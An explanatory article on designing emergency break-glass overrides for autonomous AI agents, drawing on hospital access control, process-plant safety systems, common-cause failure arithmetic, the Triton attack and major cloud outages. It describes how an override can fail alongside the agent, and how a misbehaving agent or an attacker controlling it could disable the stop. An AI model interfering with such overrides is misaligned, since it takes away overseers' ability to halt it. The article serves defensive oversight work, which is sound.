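# Emergency overrides for autonomous AI systems that still work when the system is down or misbehaving

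## What a break-glass override is and what it must do

A break-glass override is an emergency way for people to stop or bypass an automated system. It stays closed in normal use, and each use leaves a record. With an autonomous AI system, it lets people halt the system and take over its work, outside normal procedure. Organisations need such overrides because they now give these systems work where failures matter. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five US and foreign partner agencies published guidance on autonomous AI systems in May and observed that organisations increasingly build these systems into mission-critical environments.

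### Origins of the term

The name "break-glass" comes from fire alarms. Many older alarm points had a pane of glass over the mechanism so that nobody could set off the alarm by leaning on it. Anyone who saw a fire could break the glass without a key or permission, and the broken pane showed others that someone had used the alarm.

Hospitals borrowed the phrase "break glass" for access to patient records. They have good reason to keep most staff out of the most sensitive records, but they can't predict every doctor who will urgently need a particular file. *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (Ferreira, Cruz-Correia et al., 2006) describes a solution for a university hospital in Porto, where more than 500 doctors used the electronic records every day. A doctor who asks for a restricted record sees a warning that the access is unauthorised and that the system will log whatever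 follows. The screen freezes until the doctor either gives up or chooses a reason for going ahead. If the doctor goes ahead, the system opens the record and notifies the doctor's superiors.

Staff could already walk into the records room and read whatever was there, and they risked punishment only if someone saw them and grew suspicious. The software kept that freedom but recorded each use of it. When the paper appeared, the hospital was not yet using the whole design. The paper also raised the concern that managers who received too many notices would stop reading them.

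The arrangement spread anyway. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* applied it to genetic information, which staff outside an authorised group can open in an emergency if they are prepared to justify it later. According to the American Medical Association, record systems in American hospitals now require further authentication and a specific reason for each use, which a member of the security or compliance staff tracks. US federal rules on health records require some emergency access procedure, according to University at Buffalo's *Emergency Access Procedure Policy (UBIT HIPAA)*.

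In the Porto design, the same software denies the doctor access and offers the override, so the override is unavailable if that software crashes. Engineers call such a control *in-band*, meaning that it passes through the system it controls. An *out-of-band* control reaches its target by a separate path. NEMA/COCIR/JIRA's *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from American, European and Japanese manufacturers' associations, already proposed emergency access for operators whose sign-in system is not working properly, as well as for those who cannot complete the normal sign-in.

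Computer administrators mostly have the harder case in mind, in which the usual methods of access have failed. *Break Glass* (Haber and Hibbert, 2018) defines breaking glass as checking out the password of a system account in such an emergency. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on practice at Google, describes a mechanism that completely bypasses the authorisation system (the software that decides who may do what). For example, if a bad update makes the authorisation system refuse legitimate requests on a large scale, the engineers who have to repair it need a way in that does not depend on it. The chapter recommends restricting this access to a small team, monitoring each use closely and testing the mechanism regularly. An *emergency account* is a highly privileged account that an organisation keeps for such situations, independent of the normal sign-in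 process.

In hospitals and server rooms, a break-glass override gives people access to something that doesn't act on its own, but an AI agent may keep acting while people try to gain access to it.

### What a running agent consists of

An *agent* is an AI model together with the program that runs it and lets it act through tools, accounts and services. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by this ability to act.

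The model only produces output. It receives a task and a description of the available tools, and it generates a request, such as to send an email, run a command or open a file. The program, which is conventional software, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which generates the next request. This cycle repeats until the task ends or something interrupts it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law provides for halting dangerous technology, makes the same distinction. A model told to send an email only emits a request, and whether the email is sent depends on the program that holds the account.

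The program can access only what its credentials allow. A *credential* is a password, key or token that lets a person or program use an account or service. If the program's only credential for a mailbox permits reading, the program cannot send a message from it, whatever the model outputs. Under the old security rule of least privilege, an agent should therefore have only the access that its current task requires. Bengio and colleagues put this rule first among their ten principles for managing agents.

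In real deployments, what Perez calls "the program" is usually several programs, including an orchestrator that drives the model and connectors through which the model calls tools. TechInformed's report on the guidance from CISA and its partners also lists outside data sources, memory and planning workflows, and mentions systems that create sub-agents to do part of a task without continuous human intervention. The division between model and program still holds, however, and Perez concludes from it that people can halt an agent without the model's cooperation. If they revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection, the program can no longer act through it, whatever the model generates. These measures cannot recall a message that has already been sent or reverse a payment that has already cleared.

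### Two conditions and two jobs

*AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), prepares operators for agents that "fail completely or behave unexpectedly". An override has to work in both cases. A system may be down because its supplier has an outage, its program has crashed or its network connection has failed. Or it may be running but doing harm because it has misread its task, gone beyond it or followed instructions that an attacker planted in its input.

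From outside, a system that is down looks different from one that is misbehaving. AWS recommends clear thresholds for switching to manual work, such as an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes or complete unavailability for five minutes. Thresholds like these should catch an outage, but if "error" means a failed request, they would miss an agent whose requests all succeed but whose actions are wrong.

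Whether the system is down or misbehaving, people have to both stop its actions and continue its work. An example shows why they have to stop the actions even of a system that is down, and continue the work even of one that is misbehaving.

Suppose a company's *security operations centre* (SOC), the team that watches its computers for attacks and responds to them, has put an agent in charge of incoming alerts. The agent sorts real attacks from false alarms, and its credentials let it disconnect a computer from the company's network, which keeps an intruder on that computer from moving to others.

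At two in the morning the model's supplier has an outage, and the agent stops responding. Alerts keep arriving, so the analysts must read them and disconnect infected machines by hand. The agent's program may still be running, with disconnection commands waiting in a queue. When the model comes back, the agent may work through five hours of stale alerts and disconnect machines that the analysts have since cleaned and returned to use. Somebody has to keep the agent from acting until the analysts have decided what it may resume.

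On another night the agent is running, but it mistakes a routine software update for an attack and disconnects every computer that installs the update, including the payroll servers. The analysts have to stop the agent, or it will disconnect each machine again a minute after they reconnect it. Once it stops, nobody is reading the alerts, some of which may be real. So the analysts have to take over manually here too, and reconnect the wrongly disconnected computers on top of their usual work.

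An override should leave the system in a *safe state*, in which it does no further harm and people can inspect or restart it. For the SOC agent, this would mean an empty command queue, an intact log and a list of the machines it has cut off. Cutting the power does not guarantee any of these, and Perez points out that it may corrupt the logs people need to reconstruct what happened. Similarly, operators shut down chemical plants in a fixed order because an abrupt halt can cause the chemical release they are trying to prevent.

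To continue the work, people need a *manual fallback*, a prepared way to deliver a defined minimum of it without the AI system. The fallback covers only a minimum because a handful of analysts will not match the agent's volume. Perez gives the examples of enough service to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies; a SOC might handle only the alerts that concern its most important servers. The instructions belong in a *runbook*, a written step-by-step guide to an emergency task. AWS expects a runbook to cover the conditions that trigger it, the manual steps, the credentials they require, the people to call and their substitutes, how long the work should take, and the criteria for going back to automation.

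Sometimes people lose contact with the agent and cannot tell whether it is down or busy. What happens next depends on whether its designers made it fail closed or fail open. When a control fails, a *fail-closed* system stops acting and a *fail-open* system carries on. Failing open suits emergency exits that open when something goes wrong, an example given in *healthcare fail open vs fail closed* (2013), a post on a health-care security blog. But if an agent that can disconnect computers fails open, it goes on disconnecting them when nobody can stop it.

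One way to make an agent fail closed is a *lease*, a permission to act that expires unless it is renewed. If the SOC agent's permission to disconnect computers lasts ten minutes, the agent will stop disconnecting them within ten minutes of a link failure, without needing a stop command. The lease will also halt a healthy agent if the renewal service breaks, and the analysts will then have to use their manual fallback.

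### Approval, off switches and backup copies

Many organisations already have controls that resemble an override. The most common is routine approval, in which the program pauses before a consequential action until a person accepts or rejects it. Bengio and colleagues recommend approval gates for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and they place them under human oversight, a separate principle from interruptibility. They are right to separate the two, because an approval gate works only while the program runs properly and submits the right actions for approval. If the designers of the SOC agent thought disconnection too routine to need approval, the agent would take the payroll servers offline without sending anyone a request. People initiate an override themselves, and they can do so whether or not the agent has paused for them.

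An ordinary off switch comes closer. It is typically a button in the agent's own control panel, and it works well for maintenance and other planned halts, when the panel, network and sign-in all work and the program responds. An emergency stop has to work even when some of these fail. It may also be rougher. Perez describes how escalators have both kinds: a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually for ordinary halts, and an emergency stop that takes effect immediately and can injure riders if someone activates it needlessly. An agent's emergency stop can also do damage, which is a reason to keep it behind glass. After either kind of stop, someone or something else still has to read the alerts that come in.

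People also use "kill switch" for a device that automatically shuts a system down when certain events occur. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that someone must anticipate and specify those events, which will often be impossible for agents that operate in novel situations. A human-operated override does not need a complete list of such events, but it does need a person to notice that something is wrong.

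The remaining candidate is a backup copy of the same AI system. A backup helps when a server breaks but does little against bad judgement. A copy of the SOC agent with the same model, instructions and credentials would be liable to mistake the same update for an attack and disconnect the same computers. Nor would it help in an outage at the model's supplier, since both copies send their requests there. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event disables both a system and the safeguard meant to stop it, and a safeguard that duplicates the system is highly exposed to such failures.

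## Why an override that shares parts with the system fails with it

A common-cause failure can disable an override just as it can disable a backup copy. Suppose the analysts use an administration page to stop the SOC agent, and both the page and the agent depend on the company's sign-in service. If that service breaks, the agent may keep running on a session it opened earlier, while the analysts, who have to sign in again, cannot reach the page even though the page itself still works.

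### The arithmetic of shared failures

How much this matters depends on three quantities. Let *f* be the number of dangerous failures per year, those in which the system does harm until people stop it. Let *p* be the chance that an override in working order fails when people use it, for example because someone revokes the wrong credential. Let *c* be the share of dangerous failures that also disable the override.

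In a share *c* of the failures, people have no working override, so the failure goes unstopped. In the remaining share, 1 − *c*, they have one, and it fails them with probability *p*. Together:

unstopped failures per year = *f* × (*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*)

The figures below are illustrative. They assume four dangerous failures a year.

| *c* | *p* | Unstopped failures per year | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|
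| 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 25 years |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.436 | 2.3 years |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.4036 | 2.5 years |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0796 | 12.6 years |

A fully independent override that fails once in a hundred uses lets one failure through in 25 years. If one system failure in ten also disables the override (*c* = 0.1), the number of unstopped failures rises almost elevenfold. Making the override itself ten times more reliable hardly helps, because no improvement in *p* can bring the total below *f* × *c*, which is 0.4 a year. Cutting *c* tenfold brings the total down to 0.08 a year. The two terms in the formula are about equal when *c* is close to *p*, so the more reliable an override is on its own, the less sharing it takes to undo that reliability. An override with *c* at 0.1 is still worth having, since it stops 89% of the failures.

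*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), a study of safety at the Large Hadron Collider, gives a formula of the same form for two protective barriers that one event can defeat together. Sakharov concludes that a fairly small shared cause can dominate the combined chance of failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them would add no protection.

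*c* is hard to measure. An organisation with four dangerous failures a year sees only eight in two years. If *c* were 0.1, the override would still have a 43% chance of working in all eight, so two years without a joint failure is weak evidence that the override is independent of the system. *c* can also rise over time, because any change to the agent, the network or the sign-in service can add a shared part without anyone noticing.

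### The beta factor

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for machinery and chemical plants have tried to measure something similar for decades. Their field is functional safety, and its general international standard is IEC 61508. They often use two or more components for the same task, such as two valves on one pipe, and need to know how often the components will fail together. The *beta factor* (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If β is 0.1 for a pair of valves, one failure in ten takes out both.

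The standard's suggested ranges for β are 0.5–5% for programmable electronics and 1–10% for equipment out in the plant, according to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*. Field experience has been worse than many calculations assumed. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and found values of 11–20% for the main equipment groups, compared with 5–7% in the industry's data handbook. The results varied widely between installations, with some having no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups and others having many.

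Copying one of these values into the formula as *c* would be a mistake, because β usually describes similar components doing the same job, whereas *c* describes an AI system and something quite different that stops it. *c* also has to include cases that engineers tend to leave out of β. Hauge and colleagues, for example, did not set out to count cascading failures, in which the failure of one component brings down another. If a malfunctioning agent floods the network with requests and so cuts off the analysts, that cascading failure belongs in *c*, as does an agent's own interference with a stop. Even specialists have not settled the terms. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that almost five decades of analysis have produced no generally accepted definition. This work still gives a reason to distrust low guesses for *c*.

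In the Norwegian study, Hauge and colleagues explain shared failures by separating the root cause, which makes a component fail, from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. For example, a calibration error is a root cause. If one technician calibrates every level sensor on a tank, the technician's routine is the coupling factor, and a single error can make all the sensors wrong. In another case, several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. They all drew hydraulic power from one unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. A dependency check is possible because people can look for coupling factors in advance, even though they can't foresee every root cause.

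### Separate shutdown systems in process plants

A refinery or chemical plant has a control system that keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where they should be, and a *safety instrumented system* of sensors, logic and valves that shuts the process down when a measurement crosses a set limit. IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for process plants, normally calls for separating the two. The control system corresponds to the AI agent and the safety system to the override, except that a safety system acts automatically while people operate an override.

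The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) lists the standard's reasons for separating safety systems from control systems. The first is to avoid common-cause failures. Separation also lets engineers change the control system without disturbing the safety system, makes the safety system easier to test and secure, and reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are sound. The reason about changes is especially important for AI agents. Plant engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems, and an agent's model, instructions and tools may change even more often. Each change to a shared part could break the override, so someone would have to retest the override each time.

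Separation comes in degrees. The 61508 Association calls a design air-gapped when the two systems have their own networks, workstations and controllers, often from different suppliers. An interfaced design adds a simple data link between them. An integrated design puts both on a common network and may give engineers a single workstation for both. A common design runs both functions on the same controller. The association describes air-gapping as a legacy concept and integrated systems as increasingly common. It warns that with integration the same person or team may build and maintain both systems, which brings back a coupling factor that separate hardware was meant to remove.

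The standard also sets rules for connections between the two systems. Under the edition published by the IEC (2003), since replaced, a failure in the link to other systems must not prevent the safety system from bringing the process to a safe state. A maintenance bypass must leave alarms and manual shutdown working. If operators view the safety system through the control system's screens, the designers must allow for those screens failing. An agent's operators could adopt all three rules. The third would rule out, for example, an emergency stop that people can find only in the agent's own control panel.

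### Triton

These measures deal mainly with accidents and can miss deliberate attacks. In 2017, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The malware gave the attackers complete remote control of these controllers. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they first got into the plant's networks, then moved through its office and industrial systems to the safety system.

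A US indictment alleges that the attackers meant the plant to run unsafely while everything appeared normal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the malware instead caused a fault that triggered two automatic emergency shutdowns. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* reports that the refinery was down for several days. The controllers helped by failing closed when they detected an anomaly. But bugs in the malware caused the anomaly, and better-written malware might have left the plant unprotected without its operators knowing.

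Accident records are of little use for estimating *c* in such a case. Two separate machines may almost never break down at the same moment, but an attacker who wants to do harm has every reason to disable the safeguard first. If the attacker can reach both, *c* for that kind of failure approaches 1. An override that must withstand attackers therefore needs its own hardware and no path by which someone who controls the agent or the office network can reach it.

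The FBI's advice to plant operators is mostly about closing such paths. Safety systems should sit on isolated networks, and the workstations that program them should never connect to any other network. If other applications need data from the safety system, a one-way gateway can send it out without letting commands in. The controllers have a physical key switch that must be in the "program" position before anyone changes them, and an alarm should show whenever it is. The equivalent for the SOC agent would be a stop control on a machine that the agent cannot use its credentials to reach or disconnect. Perez proposes the same separation for checking who sent a stop command and whether they had the authority to send it. These checks should work independently of the agent, because otherwise the agent, or someone who has taken it over, could reject a valid command.

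### A dependency check

To find the shared parts, the people responsible for an override can write down each action in an emergency, from noticing the problem to confirming that the agent has stopped, along with everything the action needs. Then they do the same for the agent and compare the lists. For each item on both, they ask whether it could fail, or fall into the wrong hands, while the agent goes on doing harm. If it could, it adds to *c*. For the SOC agent, the check might go like this:

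1. Network. The analysts' stop command may cross the same office network as the agent's own traffic. Since this agent can disconnect computers, it could also disconnect the workstation they would use to stop it. A laptop with a mobile-data connection avoids this, provided the connection doesn't rejoin the office network on its way to the stop control.
2. Sign-in. An agent with an open session may keep working for hours after the sign-in service fails, but an analyst who needs a new session is locked out at once. The check should include the second step of signing in, such as a code sent to a phone, which may depend on the same service. The usual remedy is an emergency account that does not.
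3. Name lookup. Computers use the domain name system (DNS) to turn the name of a server into its numerical address. When this lookup fails, the stop control may be running normally and still be unreachable by name, while the agent continues over connections that are already open. Analysts can keep the numerical addresses on file, but they need to test them, since some services refuse connections made that way.
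4. Cloud region. Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, and a fault can affect a whole region. If the agent's program and the stop control run in the same one, moving the stop control elsewhere helps. The team should also find out where the cloud company runs the administrative service that carries out the stop, because it may not be in the region where the agent runs.
5. Model provider. An override may contain AI of its own, such as a second model that watches the agent or an assistant that finds the right runbook. If it relies on the agent's provider or model, it has the same weaknesses as a backup copy of the agent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) warns that when an agent's safety layers rest on one underlying model, that model can bring down three layers at once.
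6. Chat channel. The team probably plans to coordinate in the company's chat program, which may need the company's sign-in service and network. The agent may also be able to read or post there. A telephone conference number from another supplier would do, as long as everyone has it beforehand.
7. Documents. A runbook on the internal website is no help when the website is down. Printed or offline copies solve this but go out of date, so someone has to replace them after each change. The copies also need protection: the FBI reports that after the August 2017 attack, the Triton group broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.
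8. Building access. If every remote route fails, somebody has to walk to the equipment. Electronic door locks may check each badge against a server on the failed network, in which case the last resort depends on the first thing that broke. A mechanical key in a sealed box gets round this.
9. People. One engineer may maintain both the agent and the override, and could make the same mistake in each. Or only one person may know how to use the override, and that person may be on a plane or already busy with the outage. A second trained person from another team reduces both risks.

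The team then needs to check what each alternative depends on. Two internet suppliers may rent the same cable, and an emergency phone may take its contacts from the company directory. Sakharov warns that variety does not guarantee independence, since different monitoring systems at the collider may detect trouble in different ways and still rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. Likewise, an organisation might have stop buttons in three programs that all send their requests to the same administrative service.

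A check on paper will miss some dependencies. Companies have discovered some only during an outage, when engineers found that they needed the failed service to start repairing it. A practical test is to block one shared part at a time on a few workstations, starting with sign-in, and have someone carry out the whole override on a harmless copy of the agent. The test should cover the whole override because, as Sakharov points out, a successful test of one part does not show that the complete protective function will work.

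The team should also run the check twice, once for stopping the agent and once for doing its work by hand, because the answers can differ. Suppose the agent and the analysts both disconnect computers through the same firewall service. If the service fails, the agent can't disconnect anything, so sharing the service does little harm when the goal is to stop the agent. But the analysts can't disconnect an infected computer either, so they can't take over the agent's work.

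### How much independence is enough

An override can't be fully independent of the system. The analysts and the agent work for the same company and act on the same computers, usually with electricity from the same grid. Even partial independence costs money. ABB, which sells combined control and safety systems for industry, argues that combining them lowers the lifetime cost of ownership and makes design changes easier. Separate equipment can also fail from disuse, for example because the emergency laptop's battery is flat or its password has expired, so *p* can rise as *c* falls.

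Regulators accept part of this objection. For safety functions with modest reliability requirements, HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, expects independence from the control system only "wherever reasonably practicable".

The formula is a better reply than an appeal to principle. Each percentage point removed from *c* prevents the same number of unstopped failures, just under 0.04 a year in the example. Suppose the sign-in service accounts for six of the ten points in *c*, the office network for two, and everything else for the last two. Making the override independent of the sign-in service and the office network would cut *c* to 0.02 and unstopped failures from 0.436 a year to about 0.12, or one in 8.4 years. That is 80% of the improvement from complete independence. Even if neglect of the new equipment raised *p* from 0.01 to 0.05, there would be 0.276 unstopped failures a year,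 still well below the original 0.436.

This split is invented, and the reply depends on the assumption that a few causes account for most of the damage. If nine causes contributed equally, removing two would bring only 22% of the gain from removing all nine. But an organisation can start without knowing the exact shares. Offline runbooks and a list of addresses cost very little, so it can fix those whatever their share and save the expensive changes for the parts that fail most often in its own incident records.

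Some sharing is harmless. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) studies autonomous systems in which a safety layer guards against failures in a machine-learning layer. It proves that the safety layer can keep its guarantee while using some of the machine-learning layer's outputs, such as lane detection in a car, if those outputs come from functions independent of the one it guards. By the same logic, the analysts' override can use the company's telephone supplier if the agent never uses the telephone and cannot interfere with it.

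Removing only the largest shared parts protects less well against attackers than against accidents. Accidents hit shared parts more or less at random, so removing the largest ones reduces the risk in proportion to their size. An attacker looks for any path that is left, and one open route from the office network to the emergency controls may be as useful as five. An organisation can therefore tolerate a few small shared causes of accidental failure, but it should try to close every route by which the agent, or anyone who has taken it over, could disable the override.

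## Outages in which the repair route failed or held

Operators sometimes publish detailed reports after large outages, and several describe engineers who could not reach the equipment they had to repair. The automation involved in the outages below was conventional software, not AI agents, and the engineers were trying to restore a service rather than stop an agent. But they needed much the same things as analysts who have to stop one: a network, a sign-in, working tools and a way to talk to each other.

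### Networks that carried their own repair traffic

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. A command meant to assess available capacity disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

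An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers stop announcing their location to the internet if they lose contact with the data centres, because lost contact usually means a faulty connection. This is sensible when one site has a problem, but the backbone failure cut off every site, so all the DNS servers stopped announcing their location at once. Nobody could find Facebook's servers, even though the DNS servers were still running.

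Facebook's engineers normally gained access over the networks that were down, and many of their internal tools needed DNS. The company's out-of-band access was also down, and Facebook does not explain why. An organisation with a separate access route therefore still has to test whether that route works when the main network is down.

Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access, so the engineers needed extra time to confirm the fault and restore the backbone. Facebook judged that better everyday security was worth the slower recovery. That tradeoff may be different for an agent that does more harm the longer it runs.

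Restarting all services at once could have caused new failures. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic might have damaged anything from electrical systems to caches. Engineers therefore restored services gradually. They drew on the company's "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, although no drill had simulated the loss of the backbone.

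Meta (2023), as the company is now called, reports that the outage lasted more than six hours and that responders had no access to any internal system, including monitoring. When the backbone returned, tens of thousands of engineers and thousands of systems queried the monitoring tools within minutes. Some tools received four to ten times their usual daily peak of queries and worked poorly for several more hours. Meta has since begun ranking queries by importance so that the tools can drop the less important ones in an emergency. It also moves each monitoring system's work out of a region about every 30 days to check that the remaining regions can handle the load. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) introduced another drill, for data centres that lose power without notice.

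Meta considered running a small monitoring system on another company's infrastructure but decided against it. Its engineers could not tell in advance which data to copy there, and in a severe outage they would have had to use unfamiliar tools. In the independence formula, outside monitoring would have lowered *c* and raised *p*. These objections are serious for a company that monitors thousands of software systems, but weaker for a control that stops one agent, because such a control needs little data and people can learn to use it in a short drill.

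When the network of Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, failed on 8 July 2022, its engineers' phones stopped working too. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the consultancy Xona Partners wrote for the Canadian regulator, describes the outage. Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information certain routers passed to the core. The core routers received more than they could process and crashed within minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service.

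Rogers originally rated the upgrade as high-risk, but an algorithm lowered the rating to "low" for this phase because earlier phases had gone well. As a result, nobody had to test the change in a laboratory or seek higher approval, which helped the mistake get through. People who widen an agent's permissions after a run of successes take a similar risk if the new permissions cover a different kind of action.

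Rogers had a management network for reaching and repairing its routers, but that network ran over the failed core, so technicians had to travel to the routers. The operations centre had no backup link from another supplier. Most staff relied on Rogers for their mobile and internet service, so the company struggled to assemble its crisis team. Staff reached the operations centre about two hours after the outage began. Nearly five hours in, Rogers was sending SIM cards from other mobile operators to its remote sites so that people there could talk to the rest of the team.

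The engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. At first they lacked the error logs, partly because of access problems. Rogers had also made several changes that night, so they did not know which one to reverse. They concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, before turning to the routers that were flooding them. Xona Partners date the outage from 4:58 a.m. to 7:00 a.m. the next day, about 26 hours, during which services gradually returned.

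Rogers had not configured a safeguard, similar to a lease, that automatically returns a router to its previous settings if the engineer who changed them loses contact before confirming the change. Xona was unsure whether this would have helped with the routers at fault.

Many phones could not reach 911 because they did not switch to another operator's network. A phone can make that switch when its own network disappears, but Rogers's radio network was still working even though the core behind it had crashed. A fallback that starts only when the main system is absent may not start when that system is only partly working. People should therefore be able to start an agent's manual fallback themselves, regardless of the results of automatic checks.

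Rogers has since built a physically separate management network and bought links from other suppliers for its operations centre and other critical sites. It gave its incident teams backup communications and limited the routing information that its core routers accept. It also decided to separate the mobile and fixed-line cores so that one failure would not take down both. In a July 2026 filing, Rogers told the CRTC that it had carried out all the measures Xona recommended (CRTC, *General Information*). Rogers had held drills before the outage, but they had not revealed the missing phones and backup links.

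### Automation that blocked its own repair

In October 2025, automation at AWS damaged the DNS records of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, and then could not repair them. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly lists the servers that should receive the database's traffic, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, update DNS to match. The copies run in separate groups of data centres, and AWS designed them with few dependencies so that they could support recovery in any scenario.

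The failure took four steps:

1. One Enactor ran into unusual delays and was still working through an old plan.
2. Another Enactor applied the newest plan everywhere and started to delete old ones.
3. The slow Enactor replaced the newest plan with its old one. It had checked that its plan was more recent than the one in force, but only at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
4. The other Enactor deleted this old plan, which was now in use. DynamoDB lost every address for its main entry point in the Northern Virginia region.

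The deletion left the records in a state that prevented every Enactor from applying another plan. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one location, but all three used the same logic and records, so one fault disabled them all.

The fault began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers identified it within 50 minutes. But some of their own tools had failed along with the database. It took them until 1:15 am to repair what AWS calls "key internal tooling", which allowed the rest of the recovery to proceed, and until 2:25 am to restore all the DNS records.

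AWS's customers had trouble with their own emergency routes. Until 1:25 am, many could not sign in to the console, the website where they manage their rented systems. Some tried the root credential, the account's most powerful login, and got errors even when they signed in to other regions. Virtual machines that were already running kept working. An agent on one of them could have kept acting while its owner could not sign in to stop it.

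The AWS customer support site also had a bypass, designed to skip a subsystem that held account information if the subsystem's responses were unsuccessful. That night the subsystem was still responding but returned invalid information, which did not trigger the bypass, and the site locked out legitimate customers until 2:40 am.

The outage continued after AWS restored the database, partly because many of its physical servers' leases had expired overnight. Each server needs a current lease with a management system before it can accept new virtual machines. The management system tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before finishing, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, and every server had a lease again by 5:28 am. An organisation that controls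 many agents through leases would need a way to renew them gradually.

Later that morning, automatic health checks began to take working equipment out of service because new machines seemed faulty until their network settings arrived. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am, and at 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic removals, which brought the equipment back and resolved the connection errors. Stopping the automation was enough because healthy machines were available. With DynamoDB, stopping the Enactors would not have brought back the deleted addresses, which people had to restore by hand.

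The main disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Afterwards, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also promised to test lease recovery and to limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove.

A year later, an automatic controller at a Google data centre in the UK blocked staff trying to work around it. The site has two electricity feeds, batteries that last about five minutes, and diesel generators. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 20 October one feed was disconnected for repairs when an underground cable fault cut the other. The controller should then have started the generators. But its sensors measured the disconnected feed on the supplier's side of the open switch, where the line was still live, so the controller registered a healthy supply and sent no start signal. A standby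 controller ran identical logic on the same readings and also failed to start the generators.

The staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but that command also went through the controller, which blocked it because of the same false reading. They then turned to a standby connection from another supply, which avoided the controller's mistake but didn't deliver power until 7:54, about an hour after the fault. The batteries had run out at 7:00, seven minutes after the fault.

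The main disruption lasted six hours and eight minutes, much longer than the power cut. Storage devices that had abruptly lost power took a long time to recover, and engineers held back other services to avoid making it worse. Google has corrected the controller's logic and rewritten the emergency procedure to include manual steps that staff can complete while the batteries last. Staff at the site now practise the procedure twice per shift.

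### Routes that engineers had prepared

Google had a better-prepared control during an earlier outage, on 12 June 2025. Its incident report, which a customer reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), concerns Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within quota. In May, Google had added code for new quota checks and a "red-button" to turn it off. The code had a bug that only a certain kind of policy change triggered. At about 10:45 am Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began to crash in every region.

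Engineers were investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The red-button was ready after about 25 minutes and fully rolled out within 40. Even with a quick diagnosis and a switch built for this code, Google needed roughly another half-hour to use it everywhere. Google does not explain how the command reached each region, but the path must have kept working when Service Control crashed.

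Turning off the faulty code did not restore every region immediately. In us-central1, one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases, and recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google's preliminary report, reposted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), gives three hours for the whole outage and about two for the regions other than us-central1. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a page on an outage tracker, lists almost seven and a half hours. For an emergency stop, the most relevant figure is the 40 minutes it took to get the faulty code turned off.

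Google's public status page also failed in the outage, so the company posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers who ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud had no signal that anything was wrong. Google promised to keep its monitoring and communications working through future outages, to roll out global data changes in stages, and to space out restarts at random intervals.

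It also planned to make Service Control fail open, meaning that requests go through when the check itself fails. Failing open makes sense for a quota but would be dangerous for a check that limits what an agent may do. An organisation that relies on a cloud company's checks to limit its agents should therefore find out whether those checks fail open or closed.

*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at Meta in which the repair route held. Meta's software runs in containers, self-contained packages that a program called a scheduler starts and stops. A faulty update caused one scheduler to stop jobs that should have kept running. One of those jobs was the store that held records the scheduler needed, so the scheduler went down too. Engineers would normally have reversed the update through the scheduler. Meta had intended a separate set of schedulers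 to manage such stores to avoid this problem, but an exception had gone unnoticed.

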